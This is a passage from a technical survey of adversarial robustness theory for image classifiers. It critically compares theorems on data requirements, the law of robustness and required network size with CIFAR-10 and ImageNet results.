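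The two-cloud model predicts a much smaller increase in data than practical networks appear to need. In the model, an ordinary classifier needs one example and a robust one needs a number proportional to $\sqrt d$, which is 55 for CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks come within about five points of perfect accuracy with 50,000 images. If the ratio applied directly to photographs, robust networks would come within about five points of their plateau with 55 times as many, or 2.8 million. For that many perfect images and a network of unlimited size, Bartoldson and colleagues' formula gives a robust accuracy of 65%, which is 25 points below the plateau. By the same formula, coming within five points would take roughly 3 billion images, about a thousand times the 2.8 million predicted from the ratio.

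The theorem does not specify its constants, so this mismatch does not contradict it. The shape of the curve is more informative. In the two-cloud model at $\epsilon=0.25$, robust error falls from 42% to below 1% when the number of examples rises from one to four. On CIFAR-10, it declines slowly over the whole measured range, and the exponent of 0.23 comes from a fitted curve, not from any theorem about robustness. The best balance between model size and data is not unusual either. Bartoldson and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate when the images are good, as in the scaling law for ordinary language models.

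A proper test of the factor $\sqrt d$ would vary image resolution while keeping the task and the attack's relative strength the same, and measure how many training images are needed to reach a given robust accuracy. Varying the attack budget would test the factor $\epsilon^2$, since doubling the budget should quadruple the number of images needed. None of the experiments described here did either for deep networks.

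### Theorems in which more data hurts

Several theorems appear to contradict this prediction. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proves that, for the same two distributions Schmidt and colleagues studied, more data can widen the gap between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers. Yifei Min, Lin Chen and Amin Karbasi showed that more data can even make the adversarially trained classifier worse.

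The error in these theorems is the error on *unaltered* test examples. The theorems are therefore about how much ordinary accuracy is lost by making a classifier robust, which removes most of the conflict. Both papers study a linear classifier trained to make the scores of the correct class as large as possible, with a cap on the size of each weight. A single feature is enough to show the mechanism. Under attack, the best weight for a feature is the cap, with the appropriate sign, if the feature's average over the training examples is larger than $\epsilon$. Otherwise the best weight is zero, because the attacker could reverse the feature.

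Suppose a feature has a true average of 1 for class +1 and a standard deviation of 2, and an attacker can shift it by up to 1.5. A learner with unlimited data would ignore the feature because its average is below 1.5. With only 4 examples, the measured average varies so much that it exceeds 1.5 about 31% of the time, and the classifier then uses the feature with the correct sign. It uses the wrong sign less than 1% of the time. The chance of using the feature falls to 16% with 16 examples and 2% with 64. The features that the classifier drops would have helped on unaltered examples, so ordinary performance gets worse as the data increases. The worst-case loss improves, because the attacker could have used each of these features to mislead the classifier.

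Min and colleagues found that more data reduces the ordinary loss when the attack is weak, but raises it almost from the start when the attack is strong. At intermediate strengths, the loss falls, rises for a while and then falls again as data is added. In 2020, Adel Javanmard, Mahdi Soltanolkotabi and Hamed Hassani derived exact formulas for the ordinary and robust error of adversarially trained linear regression when the numbers of examples and weights grow in proportion. In that setting, ordinary linear regression is also known to get worse with more data when there are nearly as many examples as weights, so a similar rise under adversarial training need not be due to the attacker.

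The supporting experiments in the two papers on classification used simulated data, support vector machines and linear regression. Training with generated images tests the prediction on deep networks. If photographs at a budget of 8/255 belonged to the strong case, more training images should have lowered the ordinary accuracy of robust networks. Instead, it rose from 77.16% to 94.40% in Wu and colleagues' comparison, and robust accuracy rose too. The higher figure is only 0.38 percentage points below the 94.78% that RobustBench lists for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, although this comparison favours the robust networks because the ordinary one had no generated images to learn from.

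CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 therefore behaves like the weak case, in which both kinds of theorem predict that more data helps. The theory also predicts that at some larger budget, more training images would start to reduce ordinary accuracy. Experiments at 8/255 can't test whether this happens in deep networks.

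## The prediction that smooth fitting needs more parameters

The most robust networks are large and trained on many images. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained small networks adversarially, and the training failed. They suggested that robustness requires a larger network because the boundary between classes must be much more complicated to stay some distance from every training image.

By an old rule of thumb, fitting $n$ examples takes about $n$ parameters, just as solving $n$ equations takes $n$ unknowns. According to the law of robustness, proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021), fitting the examples *smoothly* takes about $d$ times as many parameters, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. A smooth function here is one with a small Lipschitz constant.

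### The law and its assumptions

Let a class of functions have $p$ parameters. With high probability over the training examples, every function $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\eta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where $\gtrsim$ hides a constant and some logarithms. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the squared error that even the best possible predictor makes, because the labels are partly random. A function whose training error is below this level has memorized some of the randomness, and $\eta$ measures how far below it is. If the labels are coin tosses of +1 and −1, then $\sigma^2=1$ and a perfect fit has $\eta=1$. The Lipschitz constant can then stay near 1 only if $p$ is of order $nd$.

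The theorem assumes the following.

- The examples are independent, the labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the loss is the squared error.
- The labels contain noise. Without it, a smooth function with few parameters might fit perfectly.
- The weights are bounded, and a small change in the weights changes the outputs only a little. The bounds may grow as a power of $n$ and $d$. Without any bound, a single real number with enough digits could select one function from an enormous list.
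- The dimension $d$ is large compared with $(\sigma\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)/\eta)^2$. Dropping this assumption costs a factor of $\sigma$ in the result.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of a few groups that each do.

Isoperimetry means that the outputs of every smooth function cluster tightly around their average. For every bounded function with Lipschitz constant $L$,

$$\Pr\big[|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big]\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

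This condition is a form of concentration of measure, which also produced the earlier limits on robust accuracy. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres satisfy it with a constant $c$ near 1 if typical points have length about 1. For $c=L=1$ and $d=3{,}072$, the probability that an output differs from the average by at least 0.1 is less than one in a million.

Photographs are much less concentrated, as their brightness shows. The sum of all pixel values divided by $\sqrt d$ is a function $f$ with a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the average brightness of photographs typically varies by a tenth of the range from black to white, $f$ varies by about 0.18 on CIFAR-10 images scaled to a typical length of 1. With $c=1$ it could vary by only about 0.018, so $c$ must be around 100. The law depends on the dimension only through $d/c$, so the images have an effective dimension of at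 most about 30.

Sorting the photographs into groups of similar brightness would lower $c$, but the theorem allows few groups. For ten groups and a 10% chance of failure, its conditions require more than 668,000 training examples.

### Counting the functions that could fit

The idea of the proof is easiest to see for coin-toss labels and a perfect fit.

1. Choose one function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ before drawing the data. Its outputs cluster within about $L/\sqrt d$ of their average. The average cannot be close to both +1 and −1, so $f$ takes at least one of these values with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
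2. Around half of the $n$ examples have the label that $f$ rarely produces. The chance that $f$ is right on all of them is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. If the class contains $N$ functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most $N$ times as large. A fit is therefore unlikely unless $\ln N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.
4. A finite list of functions can approximate the whole class closely enough, and $\ln N$ for this list is about $p$ times a logarithm. So $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, up to that logarithm.

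Bubeck and Sellke show that if a function fits the training data imperfectly but with error below the noise level, its outputs must correlate with the noise in the labels. Under isoperimetry, this correlation is about as unlikely as a perfect fit.

The bound on the weights matters little in practice, because a network stored in 32-bit numbers is one of a finite list with $\ln N$ at most about $22p$. It matters more in theory, because Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. For two layers, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that no bound is necessary. Shmalo proved this up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (2026). The key step is showing that a smooth function can have only slight kinks, however large the weights that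 produce them.

Pruning a large network does not avoid the law either. If only $s$ weights are nonzero, $s$ replaces $p$, apart from another logarithm.

On ideal data such as points on a sphere, about $nd$ parameters are also enough. Bubeck and Sellke place a bump around each training point, with height equal to the point's label. The resulting function has $n(d+1)$ parameters and a Lipschitz constant of order 1. But new points on a high-dimensional sphere almost always lie outside every bump, where the function is zero, so a function can fit its training examples perfectly and smoothly and still be useless on new ones.

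The hidden constants are large. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a version with every constant written out,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \frac{\eta}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{cQ}},$$

where $Q$ is $p$ times a logarithm plus a small term for the chance of failure. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with coin-toss labels, a perfect fit and $c=1$, this forces a Lipschitz constant above 1 only if the class has fewer than 150 parameters. Peter did not try to make the constants small, but as it stands the law fails the number test for any practical network. Comparisons with experiments therefore leave the constants and logarithms out.

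### What remains without isoperimetry

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. The outputs of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ then lie in an interval of length $2L$, so they may spread over a distance of order $L$ where isoperimetry would allow only $L/\sqrt d$. The first step of the counting argument loses its factor of $d$, and the law becomes

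$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \eta\sqrt{\frac np}.$$

Under the new bound, a smooth fit requires only about $n$ parameters. For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000, compared with 154 million under the original law. The new bound also holds for distances in the maximum norm.

Wu and colleagues conclude that moderately sized networks may be enough for smooth fitting. This may be true for photographs, but their theorem does not prove it. The theorem gives a weaker requirement because it has to cover every distribution, including those on which smooth fitting is easy. They also say that networks with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly and that 10 to 100 million are enough for ImageNet, but they cite no experiment or reference to support these figures.

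They also present the bound as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for weights of moderate size. But the conjecture is about $\sqrt{n/m}$ for a network with $m$ *neurons*, and such a network has about $md$ parameters. Their bound is therefore smaller than the conjectured one by a factor of $\sqrt d$, or 55 for CIFAR-10.

Their second theorem applies to networks of any size. Many points in a ball must crowd together, and a function that fits noisy labels on crowded points must be steep. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at least of order $\eta\,n^{1/d}$. They describe this as a curse of big data and suggest a smaller training set might sometimes improve robustness. In 3,072 dimensions, however, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004 for 50,000 images and 1.006 for 300 million, so the crowding is negligible. Even with 30 effective dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ rises only from 1.4 to 1.9.

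### MNIST and the forecast for ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, and called the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust test accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 90% when the networks reached about 200,000 parameters, and was roughly 95% at about 3 million.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so $nd$ is 47 million, far above either size. Bubeck and Sellke therefore replaced the number of pixels with an *effective dimension*, roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. Published estimates for MNIST are slightly above 10. Allowing for values from 15 to 150, they predicted that a smooth fit needs 1 to 10 million parameters. This prediction overlaps with the upper part of the observed range and is closer to that range than the rule of one parameter per example is.

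The agreement is loose, since the predicted range spans a factor of ten and the jump at 200,000 parameters would correspond to an effective dimension of only 3. A network that gives every digit the same label scores about 10%, so the smallest networks had not fitted the training images at all. They may have been too small for a smooth fit, consistent with the law, or training may have failed to find one, which would also explain the jump. The experiments also measured test accuracy under attacks in the maximum norm, whereas the law concerns training error and straight-line distance.

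Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust networks for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They based this on 14 million images with about 200,000 numbers each, and assumed that the effective dimension was a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than 200,000. The networks then trained for the task had 0.1 to 1 billion parameters, so size alone might have been limiting their robustness.

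The prediction depends heavily on the effective dimension. One of the studies behind the MNIST estimate puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. The requirement is then 560 million parameters, and some networks were already that large. Most robust ImageNet networks also train on a subset of 1.28 million images, which divides the requirement by 11.

Robustness on ImageNet has since improved greatly without networks of the predicted size. RobustBench lists an accuracy of 38.14% at a budget of 4/255 for a network from 2020, and 59.56% for one from 2023 with about 200 million parameters. In 2024, Zeyu Wang and colleagues reached about 71% with a billion parameters, after adversarial training on more than a billion web images. These results do not strictly refute the prediction, which included no threshold for good accuracy, but they make it unlikely that a shortage of parameters was the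 main reason for accuracies near 40%.

### The numbers for CIFAR-10

For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, $nd$ is 153.6 million. WideResNet-70-16 exceeds this with 267 million weights, yet when Gowal and colleagues trained it without additional images, it mislabelled 43% of attacked test images. This is consistent with the law. A smooth fit to the training examples requires enough parameters, but having them does not guarantee that training will find such a fit, or that the fit will be right on test images.

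The figure of 154 million is also far too high for this task because it assumes coin-toss labels, whereas real labels are mostly correct. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3% of labels in widely used datasets are wrong. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, this makes $\sigma^2$ about 0.13, and the number of parameters needed for a perfect fit shrinks in proportion.

It also assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1, which makes the function much smoother than it needs to be to resist the usual attack. That attack, of size 8/255, moves an image by at most 1.74, or about 6% of its typical length of 30. If a function outputs the correct value of +1 or −1 on a training image, its sign stays correct under this attack as long as its Lipschitz constant is below 17 when images are scaled to length 1. The required number of parameters is inversely proportional to the square of this constant.

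| Assumptions for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Parameters required, leaving out constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Coin-toss labels, Lipschitz constant 1, 3,072 dimensions | 154 million |
| The same with 30 effective dimensions | 1.5 million |
| 3.3% wrong labels, Lipschitz constant 1, 3,072 dimensions | 20 million |
| 3.3% wrong labels, Lipschitz constant 17, 3,072 dimensions | 66,000 |

Under the last set of assumptions, the law requires little more than one parameter per image. This makes it less surprising that wide residual networks with around 40 million weights can fit attacked CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly. Network size doesn't appear to prevent a robust fit on this dataset, and the difficulty is in generalizing from training images to test images.

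The mismatch is the opposite with generated images. For 300 million of them, $nd$ is about 920 billion. The leading network on RobustBench was trained on at least that many and has 366 million weights, about 2,500 times fewer than the theory requires for a Lipschitz constant of 1. Yet it is much more robust than the networks trained on 50,000 images.

The law does not apply to this network, because the network does not fit its training data below the noise level. No classifier can have an expected error below the noise level on new examples. A network that sees each image only once or a few times has little opportunity to memorize wrong labels, so its error on the training images stays close to its error on new ones. Bubeck and Sellke themselves note that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the need for a large network.

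Larger networks still tend to be more robust when trained on generated images, as the scaling law for robust accuracy shows. Since these networks are not memorizing noise, the law of robustness cannot explain this trend.

### Networks of equal size can differ in robustness

A law that depends only on size cannot rank networks of the same size. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) uses two simple models to show how much such a law leaves out. The paper measures each model's sensitivity, which is the length of a test input multiplied by the steepness of the model's output at that input.

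The first model is a two-layer network with a random first layer, and training adjusts only the last layer. For many common activations, its sensitivity grows at least as fast as $n^{1/6}$, however many neurons it has. The second model approximates a network by its response to small changes in its starting weights. If the activation gives the same output for $t$ and $-t$, the sensitivity is at most of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, the lowest value the law allows. So two models with the same data and number of parameters can differ in whether they are robust. In experiments with pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the activation $t^2$ gave much lower sensitivity than the common tanh function.

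The Lipschitz constant is also an awkward measure for classifiers, because it depends on the scale of the scores. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the average distance from an input to the nearest input the classifier labels differently. The paper proves that a classifier fitting noisy labels too well can keep this distance large only if $p$ is again of order $nd$.

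They then trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each labelled at least 99% of the training images correctly. The average distance rose with width and then levelled off. This is compatible with the law, which limits the distance at a given network size but does not imply that larger networks will reach the limit. Test accuracy also rose with width, so the wider networks may have been more stable simply because they had learned the classes better.

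Kim and colleagues found near-zero correlations between the number of weights and robustness. These results also provide no evidence that size alone determines robustness, though the study covered only three designs.

### From smooth fitting to robust generalization

Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between their law and robust generalization an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, attempt to connect the two. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ has an ordinary training error of $\sigma^2-\eta$, and an attacker can move each input by a distance $\rho$. The attack changes each output by at most $L\rho$, so the robust training error is at most $(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\eta}+L\rho)^2$. The robust test error is at least $\sigma^2$, since no predictor can do better even without an attack. Subtracting gives

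$$\text{robust generalization gap}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\eta}+L\rho\big)^2.$$

The argument is correct, but the gap it guarantees is small. With 3.3% wrong labels and a perfect ordinary fit, the lower bound is at most 0.13. A confident wrong answer has a squared error of 4, so this is equivalent to about 3% of answers being confidently wrong. The measured gap on CIFAR-10 is around 50 percentage points. The guaranteed gap comes entirely from memorized label noise, which also widens the ordinary gap. A stronger attack makes the bound smaller, so the bound cannot explain why the robust gap is wider than the ordinary one. For the usual attack, the bound falls below zero once the Lipschitz constant exceeds about 6.

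More and colleagues then combine this inequality with Rademacher complexity to obtain lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. For the whole class of smooth functions, their bound has the same order, $n^{1/d}$, as that of Wu and colleagues. For functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on the attack size $\rho$ and is informative only if $\eta$ exceeds a constant times $n^{-1/d}$. CIFAR-10 does not meet this condition, because $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996, $\eta$ is at most 1, and one step of the proof alone contributes a factor of about 17 to the constant. The paper reports no experiments.

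None of these bounds includes the number of parameters, and combining them with the original law does not give a bound that does. Under that law, a small network that fits noise must have a large Lipschitz constant, but More and colleagues' lower bound on the gap disappears when the Lipschitz constant is large. So the two results together do not imply that small networks have wide robust gaps.

A large Lipschitz constant does not imply a high robust test error either, because it measures the function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data and still be almost flat on average, with all its steepness in tiny regions. An attacker can exploit those regions only if test images lie close to them, and the law gives no information about where the regions are.

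## The prediction that robust networks must be exponentially large

The law of robustness limits how smoothly a network of a given size can fit its training examples, but it does not determine how large a network must be to withstand attacks on new ones. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the classes are well separated, a network with about $Nd$ parameters can withstand attacks on $N$ training examples with $d$ coordinates each. To withstand attacks on new examples, the network may need a number of parameters that grows exponentially with $d$, even when the classes are linearly separable.

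They conjecture that this difference explains the robust generalization gap. Practical networks would then be large enough to fit attacked training images but too small to represent any classifier that is also robust on test images. If so, better training methods and more data could do little to improve the test robustness of a network of fixed size.

### Fitting attacked training images

The network that fits the training examples is essentially a lookup table. For each training picture of a ship, a small subnetwork computes the distance between the input and that picture. It turns the distance into a score, above 3/4 within the attacker's reach and below $1/(2N)$ at the distance of any picture from another class. The network adds up the scores and outputs "ship" if the total exceeds 5/8. One nearby ship is enough to exceed this threshold, while $N$ distant ones together contribute at most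 1/2. Each distance takes about $d$ parameters to compute, so the total is about $Nd$ ignoring logarithmic factors, or 154 million for CIFAR-10.

The theorem covers attacks up to a quarter of the smallest distance between classes. Yang and colleagues found that distance to be 0.212 on CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm, so the limit is 0.053, which is above the usual attack size of 8/255 (about 0.031).

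*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) works out how the required network size depends on the strength of the attack. It measures strength by a ratio $\rho$, the attack's straight-line (l2) length divided by half the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. At $\rho = 1$, the perturbation sets of the closest such pair touch, so no continuous function can be right on both sets.

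*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives a smallest l2 distance of 3.61 for CIFAR-10. Half that distance is 1.805, so the usual l2 budget of 0.5 has a ratio of 0.28. The usual maximum-norm attack can move an image by up to 1.74 in l2 distance, and an l2 attack of that size has a ratio of 0.96. The paper used 10,000 images without duplicates. The full training set may contain a closer pair, which would raise both ratios.

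When there are more examples than coordinates and the ratio is neither tiny nor almost 1, the number of parameters $P$ needed to fit every possible dataset satisfies, without constants and logarithms,

$$\rho^2d^2+\sqrt{\frac{N}{1-\rho^2}}\ \lesssim\ P\ \lesssim\ N d^2\rho^4 .$$

| l2 attack on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Ratio | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.7 million | 2.8 billion |
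| Length 1.74 | 0.96 | 8.8 million | 410 billion |

The lower bound comes mostly from the first layer. Suppose one class contains only zero, and the other contains the $d$ points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. A first layer with $m$ neurons passes on only $m$ combinations of the coordinates. If $m$ is below $\rho^2d$, the attacker can shift zero and one of the other points until all $m$ combinations match, so the later layers receive the same input for both. At a ratio of 0.28, the first layer needs about 236 neurons, each with 3,072 weights.

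The upper bound of 2.8 billion is larger than the 154 million of Li and colleagues partly because Kim, Moon and Yun count every weight in a layer, while Li and colleagues count only the nonzero ones. Both papers analyse fully connected networks, whereas image networks reuse the same weights across the picture.

Kim, Moon and Yun also prove that robustness requires no extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors, when the ratio is below $1/(5N\sqrt d)$. For CIFAR-10 this threshold is about $7\times10^{-8}$, so an attack within it is far too small to change even one stored pixel value by one step.

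The lookup-table construction is also relevant to the network that failed to fit attacked pictures of planes, birds and ships. With 3,000 pictures, $Nd$ is about 9 million, and the network had about 36 million weights. Dai and colleagues say the network could have failed because its class of functions was too limited or because optimization failed. The construction makes failed optimization the more likely cause, although its hidden constants prevent a firm conclusion. They also note that the shortfall was much larger than in earlier studies with two classes.

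### A distribution that defeats every practical network

The proof of the exponential lower bound starts from images with one fragile clue to their class. In a three-pixel example, the first two pixels each take one of four brightness values, which gives 16 possible backgrounds. A single coin toss for each background fixes its label as "ship" or "truck". The third pixel is slightly lighter than mid-grey for ships and slightly darker for trucks.

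An ordinary classifier can use the third pixel alone, so a linear boundary is enough to separate the classes. An attacker can set that pixel to mid-grey in every image but cannot turn one background into another. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the background, which means it must encode the results of all 16 coin tosses.

With $d$ pixels and a distance $s$ between classes, each of the $d-1$ background pixels can take $K=\lfloor 1/s\rfloor$ values, so there are $n=K^{d-1}$ backgrounds.

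1. Suppose that for each of the $2^n$ possible sets of coin tosses, some network with at most $M$ parameters gets at least 90% of the backgrounds right under attack.
2. A single larger network with about $M^3$ weights can imitate all of these networks, because setting some of its weights to zero reproduces any of them.
3. The larger network can therefore match any labelling of the $n$ mid-grey pictures to within 10%. By Sauer's lemma, its VC dimension must be at least $n/20$.
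4. The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows at most about as fast as the square of its number of weights. So $M^6$ must be at least of order $n$, and $M$ at least of order $n^{1/6}$.

For $d=3{,}072$ and the CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212, $K$ is 4 and there are about $10^{1849}$ backgrounds, so a robust network would need on the order of $10^{308}$ parameters. The bound applies to attacks of any size because the third pixel's deviation from grey can be arbitrarily small. It also extends to any other family of models whose VC dimension grows polynomially with the number of parameters.

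But a learner would fail on this distribution even with a network of that size. Each training example reveals one coin toss, so after 50,000 examples practically every background in the test set is still new. Once the attacker has hidden the clue, the learner can only guess the label. The robust error would be about 50% for a network of any size. The construction therefore does not show whether robust learning fails for lack of parameters or lack of data.

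Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, relate the width a two-layer network needs to the number of training examples it needs for ordinary accuracy. They show that a network of width $W_0$ can classify some distributions perfectly, but that learning them takes on the order of $dW_0$ training examples. With fewer examples, at any width, some network that minimizes the training loss still makes errors on new data. They also prove a bound that holds for every distribution, but it is very weak. In 3,072 dimensions, a distribution that needs a width of at least $2^{3073}$ is only guaranteed to need more than about 2,260 examples.

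### The conjecture and the evidence from photographs

The theorem establishes that hard distributions exist, but it supports the conjecture only if photographs resemble them. Photographs differ in an important respect, because the attacker in the construction removes everything a learner could generalize from. People and the leading network on RobustBench still label most attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so attacked photographs evidently keep a good deal of information that carries over from one picture to another.

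Keeping the network's size fixed allows a more direct test. Generated images and better training methods raised the robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 by more than 13 percentage points without adding any weights. At least that part of the shortfall therefore came from the data or the training method rather than from limited expressive power, which is the cause Li and colleagues conjecture.

Size might still account for part of what remains. Robust accuracy improves steadily as networks grow, whereas if photographs were like the coin-toss images, it would stay near chance until networks became astronomically large. By the scaling law for robust accuracy, limited size lowers that accuracy by about 12 percentage points for a network with 6 million weights and by about 5 for one with 316 million.

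Yu and colleagues offer a related explanation for ordinarily trained networks. They prove that a two-layer network with the lowest possible loss on unaltered images has limited robust accuracy if some slightly altered version of the training set is much harder to fit. Training then favours simple features over robust ones. This could apply to ordinarily trained networks, which have almost no robustness, but it is less promising for the robust generalization gap, because adversarially trained networks fit their attacked training images.

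### Images on a low-dimensional surface

Rotating a ship, moving it or changing the light alters thousands of pixel values, but one or a few numbers can describe each change. If $k$ numbers describe every picture, the pictures lie on a $k$-dimensional surface inside the $d$-dimensional space. Li and colleagues prove that the required network size is then exponential in roughly $k$ instead of $d$.

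Recent measurements put $k$ near 20. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated the dimension of CIFAR-10 classes from the distances between images. On a flat sheet, a point's second-closest neighbour is typically 41% further away than its closest. In 20 dimensions it is typically only 3.5% further away, because a neighbour can lie in so many more directions. For photographs of one class, the ratios between these two distances correspond to about 20 dimensions. The method underestimates the dimension unless the sample grows exponentially with it, but Salvatore and colleagues consider their samples of photographs large enough.

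For classes a distance $s$ apart in the maximum norm, the lower bound is of order

$$\Big(s\sqrt{d/k}\Big)^{-k/2}.$$

With $k=20$ and $s=0.212$, the bracket is 2.6 and the bound is 0.00006 parameters. At about 0.063, the smallest distance at which the usual attack still leaves the classes apart, the bound is about 12 parameters.

These values are so small because the formula omits the volume of the surface and several factors that are themselves exponential in $k$. The answer is very different for a specific surface, such as the set of images whose 3,072 numbers are divided into 20 blocks, with the same value throughout each block. If each block can take five values, 0.25 apart, there are $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, images. If these are labelled at random, the network's VC dimension must be of that order. Taking the square root, as in the proof, gives about 10 million parameters.

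The upper bound has the form $\big(\sqrt d/a\big)^{\tilde k}$, where $a$ is half the class distance minus the size of the attack. The exponent $\tilde k$ is of order $k\log d$, again with an unknown constant.

| Calculation for $k=20$ | Class distance | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound without constants | 0.212 | less than 1 |
| Lower bound without constants | 0.063 | 12 |
| Coin-toss labels on 20 blocks | 0.212 | 10 million |
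| Coin-toss labels on 20 blocks | 0.063 | 1 trillion |
| Upper bound, exponent 20 | 0.212 | $10^{57}$ |
| Upper bound, exponent $20\ln d$, about 161 | 0.212 | $10^{461}$ |

The results for surfaces therefore don't predict any particular network size for photographs. They have two other limitations as an explanation of the robust gap. First, the upper bound assumes that an attacker can only produce images on the surface, in effect other natural images, whereas PGD changes each pixel value separately and usually leaves the surface. Second, the proof of the lower bound doesn't involve an attacker. It assigns random labels to widely spaced points and shows that a small network cannot reproduce them, which makes ordinary classification just as hard as robust classification. The lower bound therefore cannot explain why networks do well on unaltered photographs and badly on attacked ones.

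Networks can improve smoothly with size even if the size they need grows exponentially with dimension. Approximating a smooth function on a $k$-dimensional surface to within $\delta$ takes on the order of $(1/\delta)^k$ parameters, so for fixed $k$ the approximation error falls as a power of the network's size. For $k=20$, doubling the network would reduce this error by about 3%. In the scaling law for robust accuracy, each doubling reduces the part of the loss that depends on size by 15%. These errors are different quantities, but larger networks seem to help more on photographs than this worst-case argument requires.

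### The inputs that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues also measured the dimension of what they called a network's perceptual manifold. For each class, this is the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%, whether or not the inputs look like anything. To sample from it, they started with random coloured static, changed the pixel values step by step to raise the probability of the class, and stopped as soon as it passed 90%.

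They measured dimension in two ways. One was the method based on neighbouring distances. The other, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ of the samples along their main directions of variation:

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10.

| Inputs of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Estimate from neighbours |
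|---|---|---|
| Photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Inputs that a standard network assigns to the class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| The same for the most robust networks | about 250 | at least about 150 |

The standard network was a wide residual network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and no robust accuracy. The images it confidently labelled as cats looked like static and varied in almost all of the 3,072 possible directions. Across 18 networks, most from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional sets of confidently labelled images. The same tendency appeared on ImageNet, where a standard network's sets had more than 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions.

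The relationship is looser for individual classes. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, close to that of the standard network, and 1,397 for dogs. The samples started to resemble real objects only in the more robust networks, and only for the classes with the lowest dimension. A network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognizable deer, dogs and horses, with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

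Salvatore and colleagues propose that high dimension causes the vulnerability. If the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, any photograph of a dog must lie close to it, so a small change is enough to reach it. They illustrate this with an $m$-dimensional ellipsoid placed randomly in $d$-dimensional space. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid includes a term $(d-m)/6$, because the ellipsoid cannot extend towards the point in the remaining $d-m$ directions. At the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

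That is a large drop, but a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, roughly four times as far as the usual attack can move an image. The ellipsoid therefore illustrates the direction of the effect but does not account for attacks of size 8/255. In real networks, the measured distance from static to the set also shrank as the dimension rose, approaching zero at the highest dimensions. Starting from photographs instead of static gave similar distances.

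The measured dimension is a participation ratio, which describes how widely the sampled points spread in different directions, so it depends on how the researchers find those points. Strictly speaking, the set of images with a probability above 90% has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. This is because a network's output changes continuously with its input, so every image in the set is surrounded by a small region of images that are also in the set.

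The sampling method may create part of the correlation. Static varies equally in every direction, so its dimension is near 3,072. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the static, so its samples stay near that dimension. A robust network requires larger changes, which move the samples further from static and can make them more alike. Robustness would then lower the measured dimension, rather than low dimension producing robustness.

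The 90% threshold also excludes many real photographs from a robust network's set, because robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give them 95% or more. Dividing all of a network's class scores by a constant would change which inputs pass the threshold without changing its classifications, so the measured dimension could change while the robust accuracy stayed the same.

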